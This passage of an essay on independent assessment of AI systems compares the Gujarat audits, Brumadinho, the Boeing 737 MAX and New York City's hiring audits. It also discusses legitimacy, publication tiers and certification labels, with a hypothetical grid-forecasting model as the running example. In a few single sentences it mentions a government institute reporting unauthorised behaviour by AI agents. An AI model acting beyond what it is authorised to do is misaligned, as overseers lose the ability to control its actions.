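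The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. If auditors erred only in the plants' favour, they reported about 65 per cent of excessive readings as compliant under the old rules and about 14 per cent under the new ones. The difference is close to that between the lenient and strict assessors in the earlier example, who passed 80 and 20 per cent of unsafe systems respectively.

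Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but according to the back-checks, 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it than at those that had. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat result is more hopeful because it suggests that different incentives can change how the same people report.

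Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk. A few very high readings under the old rules also account for part of the average effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

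Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits in January 2015.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus itself helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would work well separately. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if nobody had back-checked them, and without random assignment they would still have wanted a reputation for leniency to attract the next client.

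### What carries over to AI

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. Parts of an AI assessment can be checked in the same way. If a certifier reports that version 4.2 of the grid model gave adequate forecasts on 980 of 1,000 test evenings, another firm can run the same version on the same evenings. A regulator could also find out whether the certifier had run the tests at all.

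Much of the assessment, though, has no known correct answer. Assessors have to judge whether the company's list of hazards is complete and whether its simulated storms resemble real ones. A second opinion on such questions measures only agreement, and two firms with similar training may make the same mistake. If pay depended on agreement, assessors would have a reason to keep unusual worries to themselves. Under that scheme, an assessor that had predicted the Claude incidents would have been paid less because it disagreed with Anthropic's own audit.

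It would be better to base bonuses on faults the regulator has planted, because the regulator then knows what the assessor should find. This tests only whether assessors can find the kinds of flaw the regulator thought of, but most regulators now know much less than that about their assessors.

The market is also very different from Gujarat's, which had hundreds of broadly similar plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Only a handful of companies may sell a given kind of grid software, and an assessor could need months to understand one product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

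Gujarat's regulator was also willing to use its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the study. More honest reports about a grid model would achieve little if no authority could suspend the model.

### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. About four months earlier, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

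A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, and engineers expect a dam with a factor below 1 to fail. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2022 complaint against Vale, the auditors had calculated a factor of 1.09, while Vale's own experts had recommended at least 1.3. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that CIAEA, an inquiry committee set up by Vale's board, found that TÜV SÜD had lowered the required minimum until the dam passed, citing a scientific article that was never intended to establish minimum factors of safety.

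TÜV SÜD's engineers saw the danger, so a lack of competence does not seem to have been the main problem. In May 2018 one wrote of the dam that "everything points that it won't pass", in a translated email quoted by Fox News (2019). BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes another, from November: "This dam has a liquefaction problem." In liquefaction, wet material that seems solid suddenly starts to flow. The assessor also had the information it needed, which prosecutors allege the two companies kept from the authorities and the public.

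The evidence points mostly to incentives. The BBC reports some evidence that inspectors worried about TÜV SÜD's contracts if they did not certify the dam, and CIAEA identified a conflict of interest in how Vale hired the company. Vale may also have looked for a firm willing to certify the dam. Fox News reports that Vale had dismissed two firms that refused, though accounts differ on the number. In March 2019 TÜV SÜD told Vale that it could not confirm the stability of several other dams, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

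TÜV SÜD denies the allegations against it. It said in a public statement that its declaration described the dam's condition when the company sent the document to Vale. That is a weak answer to emails that predate the declaration. A certifier of AI could use the same defence after a harmful update, often with better reason, because the system that failed might differ from the one it had examined.

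Legal consequences for the assessor have been slow. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD and alleged collusion between the companies (Agência Brasil, 2020). The *Q&A* by ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, gives 23 February 2026 as the start of the criminal hearings. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records, Munich prosecutors expected to finish their investigation in late 2026 or early 2027, nearly eight years after the collapse. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about 37.7 billion reais (some $7 billion) in reparations. TÜV SÜD's accounts from around that time show €28.5 million for its defence and legal costs (Agência Brasil, 2021).

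### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor led a flight-control program, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing. It authorises some of Boeing's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries.

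In its final report of September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. It also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Several authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

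Unlike at Brumadinho, the certifier also lacked important information. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff continued to work from the old figure. Not everyone who needed to reassess the software knew it had gained more control over the aircraft, much as the grid model would gain more control over the grid if it could start power stations itself. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from several countries' aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA's competence was also in doubt, because the panel questioned whether the office that supervised Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

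Boeing paid far more than TÜV SÜD has. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. In November 2025, after Boeing reached another agreement with the government, a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees, probably because the agency could not easily replace Boeing's engineers. But a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the employees who act for it, and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with their work. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some proposals would embed outside assessors within AI companies, which may raise the same issue. Embedding could give the assessors excellent access, but Boeing's experience suggests that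 someone other than the company should pay them, and that they need a protected way to report problems.

### Accreditation, licensing and registration

Accreditation is the usual answer to doubts about an assessor. In the EU each country has a single national accreditation body, so a certifier can't easily shop for a lenient one. But certifiers still pay their accreditor's fees, and accreditors see only a sample of the certifiers' work. For AI, accreditors also need agreement on what counts as a competent assessment. The White House accord on outside assessments doesn't help here, since Desai points out that it never defines who qualifies to carry them out.

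A state can go further and require AI assessors to hold a licence, or to register so that it knows who they are. Either measure lets the authorities exclude dishonest firms. But Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's certification and could lose it, and 29 per cent of the readings in their reports still falsely showed compliance. The regulator had little idea whom to exclude until someone repeated the measurements. A demanding licence would also reduce the number of assessors when there are already too few.

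Registration would be more useful against shopping if it covered each assessment as well as each assessor. If the grid-software company had to register every engagement before work began, the regulator could see that two certifiers had left without issuing a certificate, and ask why. Medical researchers similarly register trials in advance so that disappointing results can't be dropped unnoticed. Some engagements will end over price disputes, so the assessor should have to record why it left.

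### Random assignment, pooled funding and a clearinghouse

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They want the US to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, but they could not choose their auditor or reward one for a favorable report.

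Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight to direct testing by federal agencies. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise. The same argument counts against their clearinghouse, since a government that can pressure an agency that tests models could also pressure one that selects the testers. Random assignment would reduce this risk by leaving officials fewer decisions to make.

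The opt-in fee is harder to defend because a developer that expects bad results can stay out. A developer that has joined can also threaten to leave, and if it is large enough, the clearinghouse may fear losing it as much as an ordinary assessor fears losing a client. A compulsory levy would be better, though it would need legislation. It could rise with revenue so that small developers paid less than the largest laboratories.

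Someone also has to decide how much the pool pays for each assessment. In Gujarat, the researchers could add up the cost of travel, samples and laboratory work, but nobody has comparable figures for assessing a grid model. If the fee is too low, assessors will cut corners, as Gujarat's auditors did. If it is generous and fixed, they may still do little unless someone checks their work.

Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of assessors. If only two firms can assess grid AI, drawing lots between them will make little difference, but preventing the company from dismissing its assessor would still help. A three-year term would give the assessor time to learn the product. But a long relationship can make the assessor too sympathetic to the company's view, so another firm should repeat some of its tests during the term and take over at the end.

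### Liability

Making assessors pay for harm that they should have prevented seems fair, and it gives them a reason to refuse bad systems. But the penalty would have to be large. In the example at the start of this section, exposure had to cost the assessor £25 million, and a small firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Compulsory insurance would at least provide money for victims, and an insurer that expected to pay claims would have a reason to check the assessor's work.

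Courts also need to establish what the assessor did wrong, and Brumadinho suggests this can take many years even when investigators have the emails. With AI, they would first have to find out which version was running and whether the fault was there when the system was assessed. Assessors facing very large liability might also refuse good but unfamiliar systems, or add so many reservations to a certificate that it would be useless.

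Assessors could reasonably be held liable for what they control, such as whether they ran the tests they reported, disclosed conflicts of interest and covered the agreed hazards. An assessor that tested version 4.2 honestly should not have to pay for a fault in version 4.7 if nobody showed it that version. The company that released version 4.7 should remain liable, with or without a certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could easily happen if a certificate shielded developers from lawsuits, as in some US state proposals, and companies could still choose their own certifiers.

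### The shortage of qualified people

All these remedies need competent assessors. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. But firms that assess other companies' systems made up a relatively small part of the market. The market's size also doesn't indicate its quality, as Gujarat's busy trade in underpriced audits shows.

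The roadmap included an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. The government also planned to bring together a group to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. These are sensible first steps, but training enough people will take years.

A team can combine skills that one person rarely has. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. For the grid model, the team would also need a power engineer. Even specialists make mistakes with systems this new, as the misconfigured Claude exercises showed.

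The number of systems a small profession can assess depends on how often each one must be reassessed. If a full assessment takes four specialists three months, it uses one person-year of work. Assessing 50 infrastructure systems once a year would then require 50 specialists, or 600 if every monthly update needed a full assessment. Approving change plans in advance may therefore be the only practical way to have outside assessment of these systems.

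Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service could then approve the firms that met them, which would give public bodies a list of suppliers. AISI probably knows more about testing advanced models than any other British public body. But it is a security research institute, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. AISI would also need help from power engineers to define a competent assessment of grid software.

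### Government testing and access by consent

A government institute doesn't need to please a developer to get paid, but it may need the developer's permission to access the model. UK AISI, for example, has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the UK's AISI had received no access before the release, although comparable US organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a government spokesperson, who said that AISI still worked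 closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. A US official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a newspaper report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

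AISI eventually tested Mythos 5.1 as one of the eight models in its October study. By then the approved partners had been using the model for weeks, so the test couldn't influence the decision to release it. For a model that controls infrastructure, that delay could matter a great deal.

Needing a developer's consent can also affect what a tester is willing to report. In August AISI had described unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. No report shows that this influenced Anthropic's decision in September, but any institute in AISI's position could reasonably wonder whether harsh findings will lose it access to the next model. A private assessor has the same worry about its next contract.

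Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by TNW, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Britain could make access for testers a condition of selling advanced models there. This would give it power over companies that want British customers, but some might release their models elsewhere first. A US government that wanted to keep a model in the US could still stop its developer from sharing it. Government testers can also come under political pressure, to treat a national champion leniently, for example. A legal right of access should therefore come with some protection for the institute's conclusions.

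A grid operator has the simpler option of requiring, in the purchase contract, that an assessor of its choice have access to every version of the model, the training records and the incident logs. The software company then has to agree before anyone knows what the assessor will find, and while it still wants the sale.

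## What publication does for legitimacy

Suppose the operator gets this clause into the contract and chooses a careful assessor, who correctly certifies version 4.2. The two million people on the grid hear only that the model has passed an independent assessment. They had no say in how much risk of a blackout the standard allows, can't find out what the assessor checked, and don't know where to complain. Some of them would object even if they believed the model was safe.

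Their objection concerns legitimacy, the quality of a decision process that gives the people affected good reason to accept its results. Legitimacy matters most when the results are bad for them. A neighbourhood might accept losing power first in a shortage if everyone could see the rule and had a chance to argue about it, but it would have a fair grievance if a software company had picked it in private, even for sensible engineering reasons.

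### Three sources of legitimacy

Scholars of the European Union used to judge its legitimacy mainly by whether people could take part in decisions (input) and whether the decisions worked well for them (output). In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2012) added throughput, which is how competent, accountable, open and inclusive the process between the two is. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) gives input, throughput and output the plainer names of political, procedural and performance legitimacy.

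| Source | Question about the grid model | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who had a say in the standard? | A public consultation before anyone fixes the acceptable risk |
| Throughput | Was the assessment competent, fair and open? | Published methods, an independent assessor and a working complaints process |
| Output | Does the model keep the power on at a reasonable cost? | Few blackouts and affordable bills |

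A technically sound certificate is evidence about output. The assessor can be right about the failure rate even if no householder could have influenced the standard and nobody outside the two companies reads the report. Good results don't fully make up for a bad process. Schmidt argues that incompetent, corrupt or biased procedures cast doubt on input and output too. After Brumadinho, for example, people living below other dams had good reason to doubt the declarations for those dams.

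Publication mainly improves throughput legitimacy. It can't give people a say in a standard that already exists, though it can give them grounds to demand changes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "thin" legality, which includes publishing rules and applying them consistently, and "thick" legality, which also requires that the public had a part in writing them. A company that published extensive results under a standard it had written itself would have only thin legality. The paper also recommends accessible ways to challenge decisions, with impartial review and effective redress.

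### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards that give the AI Act's requirements most of their practical meaning. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate this work and are writing the rules for their own products. According to Euronews (2025), the group identified 143 committee members, of whom 55 per cent represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, while civil society made up 9 per cent of the total.

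The count comes from campaigners against corporate lobbying, and it may be incomplete. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the committee's size as more than 300 experts. But for civil society to make up even a quarter of 300 members, it would have to account for about 40 per cent of those the campaigners didn't count, which seems unlikely.

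Companies have a legitimate place on the committee, since a standard for grid software written without engineers would probably be useless. But few other people are able to take part. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. A large company can send a team, while a consumer group may have only one person, who also has other duties. The institute also doubted that either the Act or the standards would answer the hard political questions behind the legal requirements.

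Outsiders can't easily follow the committee's work either. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that there were no minutes and no list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting, and that a code of conduct made it mandatory for all participants. Yet in November 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told readers of its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all ongoing projects were subject to confidentiality requirements. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it adopts these standards.

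Some privacy helps people negotiate, because they can change their minds without embarrassment. Privacy is harder to justify once a standard is finished, but standards bodies usually charge for copies. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. A university engineer shouldn't have to buy the standard to check whether the grid model's assessor did its job.

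### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Regulating for trust* (2023) notes that governments often assume the right regulation can shape people's trust in AI. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise how the EU has tried to do this. They argue that the Commission's original proposal treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Providers have to reduce a high-risk system's risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and a conformity assessment is then supposed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The final Act kept the requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

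Laux and colleagues object mainly that deciding what risk is "acceptable" is a value judgement, and the Act leaves it mostly to developers, who want to sell the system. The people who bear the risk have no defined role in that decision. Laux and colleagues also think trustworthiness has to be established repeatedly, through checks, communication and accountability, so it makes little sense to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it.

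The grid shows why expertise can't settle the matter. Suppose that extra reserve would cost £6 million a year, or £3 per person, and would cut the yearly chance of a major blackout from 2 to 1 per cent. If a blackout does £500 million of damage, the expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.01) × £500 million = £5 million a year

The reserve therefore costs £1 million a year more than it saves. But suppose a blackout would also kill ten people who depend on medical equipment at home. The reserve would then save an average of 0.1 lives a year, at a net cost of £10 million per life. An engineer can calculate that figure, but has no special authority to decide whether it is too much.

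Some scholars of regulation would leave cost-benefit decisions to experts because people often misjudge unfamiliar risks. Laux and colleagues, drawing on political theory, answer that knowing less about a technology doesn't mean having less right to a say in it. This seems correct for the £10 million question, but not for whether the blackout risk is really 2 per cent.

Defenders of the Act can also point out that elected politicians passed it and decided which uses to ban and which to call high-risk, so it has some input legitimacy. The Act also requires providers to manage risks continuously and monitor their systems after sale, which partly answers the complaint about one-off labels. But the politicians didn't set an acceptable risk of a blackout, and under self-assessment the provider decides it.

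*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more sympathetic to the Act. In this reading, risk classes and the CE marking are proxies for trustworthiness. Nobody has time to investigate every product, so people rely on a mark, and regulators oversee the process behind it. This describes how people buy simple products such as kettles reasonably well, but it fits the grid model less well because no outsider has to check the provider's assessment before release.

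The best solution is probably to separate the two jobs. A regulator could set the acceptable risk of a blackout after a public consultation and publish its reasons, including the cost of a stricter limit. The assessor would then decide only whether the model met the limit. People who thought £10 million was a reasonable amount to spend to save a life would at least know to take their objections to the regulator.

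### What there is to publish

Publishing everything would not help much. CDEI, the British government centre that compared certification schemes in other sectors, found that credible schemes explain their goals, definitions and methods, and report results and their significance in suitable detail, rather than simply releasing all their information. For the grid model, different people could use different pieces of the published information.

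| What is published | Who can use it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and scope | Householders, journalists | Seeing whether the assessor examined the model or only the company's management, and whether the model may act alone |
| Test methods | University engineers, other assessors | Repeating tests and noticing missing cases, such as very cold evenings |
| Failures found | Operators, other developers | Preparing for known weaknesses and looking for the same fault elsewhere |
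| Version history | Operators, accident investigators | Matching the evidence to the version in service |
| Incidents | Regulators, insurers, other operators | Finding patterns that no single site would reveal |
| Suspensions and withdrawals | Buyers, the public | Learning that a certificate no longer holds |
| Assessor's fees and conflicts | Journalists, accreditors | Judging whether the assessor had a reason to be lenient, or too little money to be thorough |

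Companies will probably resist publishing the fees, but the fees can be very informative. In Gujarat, anyone who had compared the auditors' fees with the cost of the work could have guessed that the auditors were skipping chimney measurements.

Assessors should also publish how many applications they refuse. If an assessor has refused none of 200 applications, a buyer should want to know why. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that an assessor is strict, though, because the assessor may just attract bad products.

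Most householders will use none of this directly. In healthcare, CDEI notes, patients often ask a doctor whether a product is trustworthy. On the grid, a consumer group or local newspaper might give householders that advice. Laux and colleagues stress that someone must actually hold developers to account, because the possibility alone doesn't justify trust. Publishing a report therefore adds very little to legitimacy if no competent outsider reads it.

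### What to keep from attackers

Infrastructure companies have a good reason not to publish everything. Suppose the assessor finds that the model badly underestimates demand when two particular weather stations fail together. An attacker who read that finding would know which two stations to disable. The company might need months to fix the fault, and the operator may not be able to run the grid without the model in the meantime.

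Secrecy also hides flaws from people who might correct them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, discusses a US executive order that set up classified tests of advanced AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this weakens the scheme's credibility, because no outsider with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

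Liu would keep the tests secret but bring in federally funded research centres, whose staff already work with the security agencies and which AI developers don't fund. The order also gives selected "trusted partners" early access to models, and Liu wants the government to publish the criteria for choosing them. Grid software is a different problem, but the solution carries over well. A regulator can keep dangerous details secret while publishing its rules and letting cleared outsiders check its work.

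A tiered system for the grid model could look like this:

| Who | What they receive | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator and cleared outside reviewers | Full findings, including test results, failures, training records and fees | Nothing |
| Grid operator | A summary with known weaknesses, tested conditions, workarounds and the version history | The developer's code and other customers' data |
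| Public | Scope, version, status and expiry date, plus the risk limit, the assessor's conflicts and a count of incidents | Details that would help an attacker |

The operator's summary has to be fairly detailed. Control-room engineers need to know about the two weather stations, because they are the people who can watch for the failure.

Companies will be tempted to call anything embarrassing a security risk. They should therefore need the regulator's permission to withhold a finding, and the regulator should set a date to review that decision, usually soon after the fix. Conflicts of interest are never a security matter. A suspension occasionally might be, because attackers could learn from it that the grid is running on its fallback, but delaying publication by a few days should be enough.

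EU law currently provides little of the public tier, since providers register these systems only with national authorities and the public may never see the registers. Even a public register can have gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The tiers also depend heavily on a regulator reading the full findings carefully, and New York's experience with hiring software gives reason to doubt that this will happen.

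### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page explains that the audit must be less than a year old and that information about it must be public. Employers must also notify applicants. The law sets no limit on bias, so it relies on publicity to improve employers' behaviour.

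The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

Researchers at Cornell University had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

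Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published report broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or has hidden a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The provider of the grid model has similar freedom when it describes its product's purpose.

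The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Hiding a bad result can be rational because a published audit would be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the maximum fine, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

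Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and 60 do well. If employers publish all 60 good results but only five of the 40 bad ones, readers will see a success rate of 92 per cent.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of these audits, so some employers did publish unflattering results. The audits were often of poor quality. Some used invented applicants, including one set whose scores came from a random number generator. Employers could also pool their data, so an employer might rely on an audit with few or none of its own applicants.

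Missing data was the most common problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If a group has A known applicants, S of whom the tool selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

S ÷ (A + x) to (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere between 40 ÷ 120, if none of them were selected, and 60 ÷ 120, if all of them were. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, and 28 per cent could be if the missing applicants resembled the others.

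The rules allow some of these gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out certain periods of data as long as the report discloses this. Under a similar rule, the grid model's assessor could leave out the worst winter of the decade and disclose the omission in a footnote.

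The city did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

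Publication helped students, civil liberties researchers and the Comptroller find faults that the responsible agency had missed. This would have been much harder if employers had sent their audits to the city in confidence. A few employers also say they stopped using such tools in New York. But nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. For infrastructure, the regulator should decide which systems are covered, and every assessment should go into one archive, including those unfavorable to the company.

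### When the published version is no longer running

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even when there was a successor, the audits often gave no version number, so nobody could tell whether a changed ratio came from different applicants or different software.

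An update to the grid model could make a published report misleading. Suppose the assessor publishes its findings on version 4.2 in January, and the company releases a new version every month. By December the operator is running version 4.13. The report is still accurate about version 4.2, but most readers will assume it describes the model now in service.

An outdated report on an AI system is worse than an old report on a bridge, because a bridge changes slowly and people can see the rust. If the company doesn't announce its updates, readers can't know that the evidence is out of date, and the report will keep reassuring them after it has stopped being a good reason to trust the model. CDEI found that in cybersecurity, more detailed certificates may need to expire sooner.

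Announcing every update in detail would bury the important ones. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which information about an update can fail to reach a user: nobody recorded it, the user can't get at it in time, or it's too technical to use. They recommend matching what each group is told to what it needs. The grid could do this with three kinds of notice:

- A public log would record the date and version number of every release and whether it passed the agreed tests. The operator should confirm which version is running, because the developer may not know.
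- Control-room engineers would get a message if an update changed the forecast for any standard cold-evening case by more than a set amount, such as 50 megawatts.
- The public would get a prominent notice if the model gained a new power over equipment, or if an update fell outside the approved plan.

Old reports should stay in the archive, clearly marked with the versions they cover. Investigators will need them after a blackout, and so will anyone checking for slow decline. Summaries of change plans would also help, though the public records of the FDA's plans are often incomplete.

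### Whether openness makes people more accepting

The evidence is mixed on whether publication increases trust, though its supporters often expect it to. Britain began to require annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use, partly to show that scientists were trustworthy. According to O'Neill, as cited by Laux and colleagues, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Laux and colleagues also cite research suggesting that transparency can lower trust in government.

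Experiments with AI mostly find that disclosure has small effects on trust. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues, people who received forecasts of political events and reoffending gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's, and making the algorithm more transparent had no strong effect on their trust. Naomi Aoki tested what the Japanese government could say about chatbots for public services. Explaining the benefits to citizens, such as quicker and more consistent answers, raised trust slightly. In a second experiment, on AI that helps write care plans for nursing patients, explaining the purpose made no clear difference, but promising that a human would stay involved raised trust.

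These results may not apply to power grids. Laux and colleagues' review covers AI in public services, and none of the nine experiments and surveys they examined most closely had participants from the EU. Telling someone why the government uses a chatbot is also very different from publishing a list of the chatbot's failures. They also discuss British research on government data science, which found that describing too many hypothetical risks might reduce trust.

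Publication can work even when it lowers trust. If a report reveals that the grid model has never been tested in severe cold, people should trust the model less. A useful experiment would give some people an honest report on a good model and others an honest report on a bad one, then compare their trust in the models. If both groups reacted in the same way, the reports would not be helping people judge which model deserves trust. Laux and colleagues add that the disappointing results for transparency don't justify secrecy, since nobody has shown that secrecy produces trust either.

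They worry more about the promise of human involvement, because a company can make that promise without improving safety. People on the grid would probably be reassured that an engineer approves every action the model takes, but on a busy night shift the engineer might approve all of them without looking. The public summary should therefore also state how often engineers have rejected the model's recommendations, and what happened when they did.

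## How people respond to certification labels

Few of the two million people on the grid will read even a public summary of the assessment. Most will notice no more than a small mark on the operator's website or their electricity bill. Across several experiments, such a mark usually raised people's trust in an AI system, sometimes by a lot, but two studies found almost no effect.

### The Swiss study

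In one of the first studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents whose ages and sexes matched the census. The study used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Before a digital service gets the label, outside auditors check it against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee reviews their report.

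Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then explained the label, and participants rated the same two systems again, this time with the label.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
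| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

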